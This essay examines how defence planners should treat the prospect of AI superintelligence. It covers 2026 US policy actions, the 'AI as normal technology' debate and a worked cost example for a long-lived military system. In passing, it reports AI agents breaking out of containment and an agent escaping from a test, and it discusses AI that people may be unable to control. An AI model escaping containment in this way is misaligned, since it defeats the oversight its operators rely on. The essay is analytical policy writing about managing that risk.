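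In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that nobody knows whether AI will progress rapidly or slowly and that the department should prepare for both. His office published the letter as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks asked whether "recursive improvement" could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would find out if China were close to achieving it. He also asked what would reveal a secret AI project, and suggested power use, cooling, chip shipments and building layouts. Hopkins's thesis lacks warning signs of this kind, but they would be better at revealing large computing projects than sudden advances in software. Banks asked for a briefing within 60 days.

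Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met. The law does not require the department to announce either, so the lack of evidence does not prove that it missed the deadline. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its very senior members could easily pass the work to subordinates, who might write something that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult decisions.

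The department had also taken a position before the committee was due to be formed. In a January strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. This advice best suits the stall, one of the five futures in the Canadian exercise. To do its job properly, the committee will have to ask whether the advice also holds for systems that people may be unable to control.

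In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed going much further in the following year's defence act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Its staff would run war games on how AGI could cause a crisis or upset existing military plans, write plans for the government's response, and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. Within a year, the chief AI officer would also have to plan how to incorporate the findings into contingency plans. This would make scenarios part of the department's routine work rather than the subject of a study.

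The amendment defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including weapons research, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. It would also have officials assess the value of a secure, centralised project to build AGI under the Pentagon. Shulman and Armstrong had warned that a state might launch such a project to gain a few months' lead, so a programme meant to prepare for a race could also help start one. The amendment places no duty on the Pentagon unless it becomes law.

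The White House has since adopted the term "superintelligence" too. On 29 September 2026 it presented an executive order and an agreement with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. President Trump then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In mid-October the White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). These steps do not replace the Pentagon committee, whose report is still due on 31 January.

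## Should planners use the idea?

Suppose a defence ministry signs a contract in 2027 for a system that takes 12 years to field and is then used for 30. The system enters service in 2039 and retires in 2069. Most current forecasts put human-level AI somewhere between the signing and the retirement, so the ministry is betting on the future of AI even if nobody there has heard of the singularity and they design the system as if AI will stay much as it is today.

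The main argument for using the idea is that planners may have to act before they know whether the event is coming. Two years of clear warning would be little use to a ministry that needs 12 years to respond. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), similarly tells policymakers that they will have to decide under uncertainty. Because the stakes are very large, it can also make sense to prepare for the event even if it probably won't happen. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of D, it saves more than it costs on average when the probability of the event is above C/D. For example, a precaution that costs 1% of the loss is worth taking if the probability is above 1%.

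Taken alone, this argument would justify spending any amount on any precaution if the possible loss were large enough. Planners also have to ask whether the precaution would work, which is especially hard to judge for a singularity. If a precaution has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the loss, the event must be ten times as likely to justify the same cost as a precaution certain to work.

### Planning for the approach

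If superhuman minds are unpredictable, nobody can say which precautions would work against them. Vinge more or less accepted this when he said a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

Planners can still prepare for the years before a singularity, when AI overtakes experts at one kind of work after another while people go on making the decisions. Much of that period is foreseeable. The leading AI systems will need chips and data centres, rivals will try to steal the systems, and attackers will use them to break into networks. Treating all of this as unknowable would be the mental block Hanson complained of.

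Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who reject most talk of superintelligence, make nearly the same distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

Planners may have little time to prepare, though. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might take less than a year. Most of the preparation would then have to happen before AGI, which could mean now. Some decisions made in that period will also still have effects after superintelligence arrives. A ministry can't know what it will need then, but it can avoid giving up abilities it could not get back, such as commanding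 its forces without a network.

### Money and attention for present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI develops like earlier technologies, the most important risks include entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and concentration of power. An official who spends the year on superintelligence has no time that year to work on these risks.

They also warn against relabelling old dangers as AI dangers. Many people have argued that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and AI may make that more urgent. But controlling dangerous materials and equipment stops bioterrorists whether or not they use AI, so a government that put AI-specific measures first could end up less safe.

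The objection is strong against spending that helps only if superintelligence arrives, but much weaker against spending that is useful anyway. Hospitals and power grids, for example, already need protection from ordinary criminals. A system for reporting AI accidents would cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as well as an agent that escapes from a test. For each item in the budget, planners can ask whether they would buy it if they knew that superintelligence would never arrive. The Pentagon's AI futures committee, which has no budget of its own, also takes little attention away from other work.

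### Does the idea feed the race?

Anyone who believes that the first state with superintelligence wins permanently has a strong reason to get there first. Zweibelson writes that no defence would protect a country from a rival's superintelligence, and that some states might consider a nuclear first strike on a country about to reach AGI. He wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead through sanctions and export controls. He thinks a lead of three to six months may be too short, while one or two years might let them proceed carefully. Yet he also writes that fear of a Chinese victory could drive "irresponsible and high-risk behaviors" in the democracies, and Chinese planners who accepted his argument would have a good reason to hurry too.

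Countries have reason to race for superintelligence only if they believe that it would be decisive and that its owner could control it. If the owner can't control it, coming first is no better than coming second. Planners can therefore take superintelligence very seriously without concluding that they should race. They can also prepare for a rival's AI without threatening anybody, by adding backups and better ways to confirm orders, which are no use for attacking another country.

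Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races between countries, because a country that deploys AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. The same is true of nuclear power, which never had a race like the one in nuclear weapons. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument does not answer Zweibelson. The objection counts heavily against any plan that depends on getting superintelligence first. Even a country that wants to compete needs resilience and risk management at the core of its strategy, as Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND.

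### A threshold that nobody has defined

A plan to act "when superintelligence arrives" only works if someone can recognise that it has arrived. The US government made that harder on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and in a poll on his social media account, 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

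The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that "super intelligence" covers whatever US law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This includes spam filters. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording.

The order also called for a new legal definition. Stanciuc reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft one for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the current definition of AI. The 60 days ended on 28 November. It is unclear whether Kratsios has delivered a draft. The definition would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

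Any plan that told officials to act once the government had "super intelligence" would have taken effect on 29 September without any change in the machines. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, but we can't tell from the force's name whether its members expect machines far beyond human ability.

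People can also keep moving an undefined threshold further away. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago sceptics promised to worry once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that people just name another sign to wait for. Narayanan and Kapoor are more charitable. They argue that a test AI has just passed often turns out to have measured less than people thought, so it is reasonable to look for a better one.

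A precise threshold can also be a poor one. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that performance on such exams is weak evidence of whether AI can replace a professional.

A planner does not need a definition of superintelligence, however. The ministry could write down in advance that it will review its design if an AI system breaks into the prototype's network after the best human testers have failed. Such a break-in would be observable and directly relevant to the decision. Because any single test may mislead, a break-in should start a review without settling its outcome.

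### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the main alternative to planning around a singularity. They see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, so they expect it to change a great deal, but over decades and under human control. Their essay separates the stages in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws adjust. A sudden advance at the first stage does little to speed up the later ones.

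One reason is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

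Habits and organisations also change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to gain much from it.

Some knowledge comes only from trying things in the world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but it took them more than two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads.

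Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. Humans are powerful because of their tools, and AI is one of those tools, so they think AI should be compared with people using AI. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are among the easiest parts of their view to test.

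Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working. They sort the measures into four groups. Three of the groups should help whatever AI turns out to be, and include measures such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. The fourth group consists of open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. These measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

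They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, and that if everybody depends on a few models, a single flaw or theft affects everyone.

They also reject calculations like the one with C and D. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past superintelligences to count, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

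Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that their view does not require AI progress to slow down. They say little about recursive self-improvement because the obstacles they have in mind are outside the machine, so a better design cannot remove them. They also wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That looks much too confident after METR's findings at Anthropic, but their argument about outside obstacles does not depend on it. They admitted that if their view is wrong, it will probably be wrong as a whole.

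Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "normal" never meant predictable, and that AI companions surprised most observers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This point is fair, since an exponential and a hyperbola also look alike at first. The post adds that the policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose may still be right.

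For security planners, the most important criticism came from the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Thompson agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he fears cyberattacks and bioweapons and thinks governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore does not protect networks, though it may protect jobs for a while.

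Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders can use the same tools, and that restrictions would gain only a few months because open models are just months behind the best closed ones. A few months could matter a good deal to a power company that is fixing its software, but they make almost no difference to a ministry that needs 12 years, so resilience is the better investment there. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide the money, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a company.

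### Rival beliefs and incompatible strategies

Zweibelson sorts people into three "tribes" with deliberately provocative names. Boomers think AI will remain a tool that people control. Doomers expect AGI to destroy or enslave humanity, or a hostile regime to win the race to AGI and use it against everyone else. Groomers think nobody can stop AGI, but that careful management could lead to a paradise. He argues that these beliefs produce incompatible strategies. The table shows what a planner in each tribe might do, including only the doomers who fear AGI itself.

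| Tribe | Likely strategy | Cost if the belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boomers | Add AI to existing forces and keep the doctrine | No defence against AI that acts on its own |
| Doomers | Stop or slow AGI everywhere | The world goes without its benefits for nothing |
| Groomers | Build AGI first, under careful control | The disaster comes sooner |

A government will struggle to persuade China to agree to stop developing AGI while openly trying to build it first, and each new export control makes it harder to build the trust a treaty needs. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem with open models, which help more people defend themselves if AI is a normal technology but let more people cause a catastrophe if it isn't.

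Zweibelson is not neutral, since he describes the boomers as being in denial. Narayanan and Kapoor fit none of his tribes, because they expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely but also expect people to stay in control. In 2023 Zweibelson thought general AI was decades away, and he now expects it within a decade. Designing a 30-year system around either forecast would have been risky, because each was one man's opinion.

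FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) notes that beliefs about where AI is going often shape policy implicitly. Planners can at least make these beliefs explicit by writing down which one each part of a plan requires.

### A system ordered in 2027

The ministry can often choose sensibly without deciding which tribe is right. The figures in this example are invented. "Arrival" means the year in which a rival gets AI that can find a way around almost any fixed defence. Arrival may be early (2033, halfway through the system's development), late (2054, halfway through its service) or not before the system retires in 2069. Each year of full service is worth 2 units.

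The fixed design costs 30 units and becomes worthless on arrival. The adaptable design costs 35 and keeps half its value after arrival. Engineers can replace its computers and software, and crews can operate it without a network. With either design, the ministry has spent 10 units by 2033, when a review clause lets it cancel. The table gives the value of the service minus the cost.

| Choice | Early arrival | Late arrival | No arrival |
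|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design, no review | −30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed design with review | −10 | 0 | 30 |
| Adaptable design with review | −5 | 10 | 25 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After an early arrival, the ministry cancels the fixed design and loses the 10 units it has spent. It continues with the adaptable design, because the remaining 25 units buy service worth 30.

Suppose the probabilities are 20% for early, 40% for late and 40% for no arrival. The first three choices are then worth 6, 10 and 13 units on average, so the adaptable design is best. A sceptic who puts them at 5%, 15% and 80% gets 22.5, 23.5 and 21.3, and should buy the fixed design with a review. If E and L are the probabilities of early and late arrival, the adaptable design is better than the fixed design with a review whenever

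$$2E + 3L > 1$$

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the probabilities. The ministry can avoid using probabilities by comparing how far each choice could fall short of the best one in hindsight. The fixed design could fall short by at most 30 units without a review and 10 with one, the adaptable design by 5, and buying nothing by 30. This method also favours the adaptable design, but it gives a very unlikely case as much weight as a likely one.

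Only the review clause can be added without making the result worse in any of the three cases. The adaptable design is a form of insurance that leaves planners 5 units worse off if AI never arrives. The real loss is probably smaller, because a system that serves until 2069 will need new computers anyway. Backups and better ways to confirm orders also belong in every version, because they are useful whatever happens to AI. Waiting for certainty means buying nothing for now, which is the best choice only if AI arrives early.

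The table's entries are meaningful only if a state still exists after arrival and still wants the system. That may not be true beyond the point where Vinge thinks prediction fails.

Several signs should prompt a review before the scheduled one:

- AI breaks into the prototype's network after the best human testers have failed.
- AI developers cut the time between one generation of models and the next from months to weeks.
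- Outside evaluators find that AI research has become several times faster without faster growth in computing power.
- AI spreads through safety-critical work, such as air traffic control, in a few years instead of decades.
- Progress on hard tasks stops for two years, which would strengthen the case for the cheaper design.

Before it signs the contract, the ministry should attach figures to these signs and name somebody outside the project to check them. That person should check at least once a year, because at the pace METR has measured, the whole approach to a singularity could happen between two reviews held five years apart.
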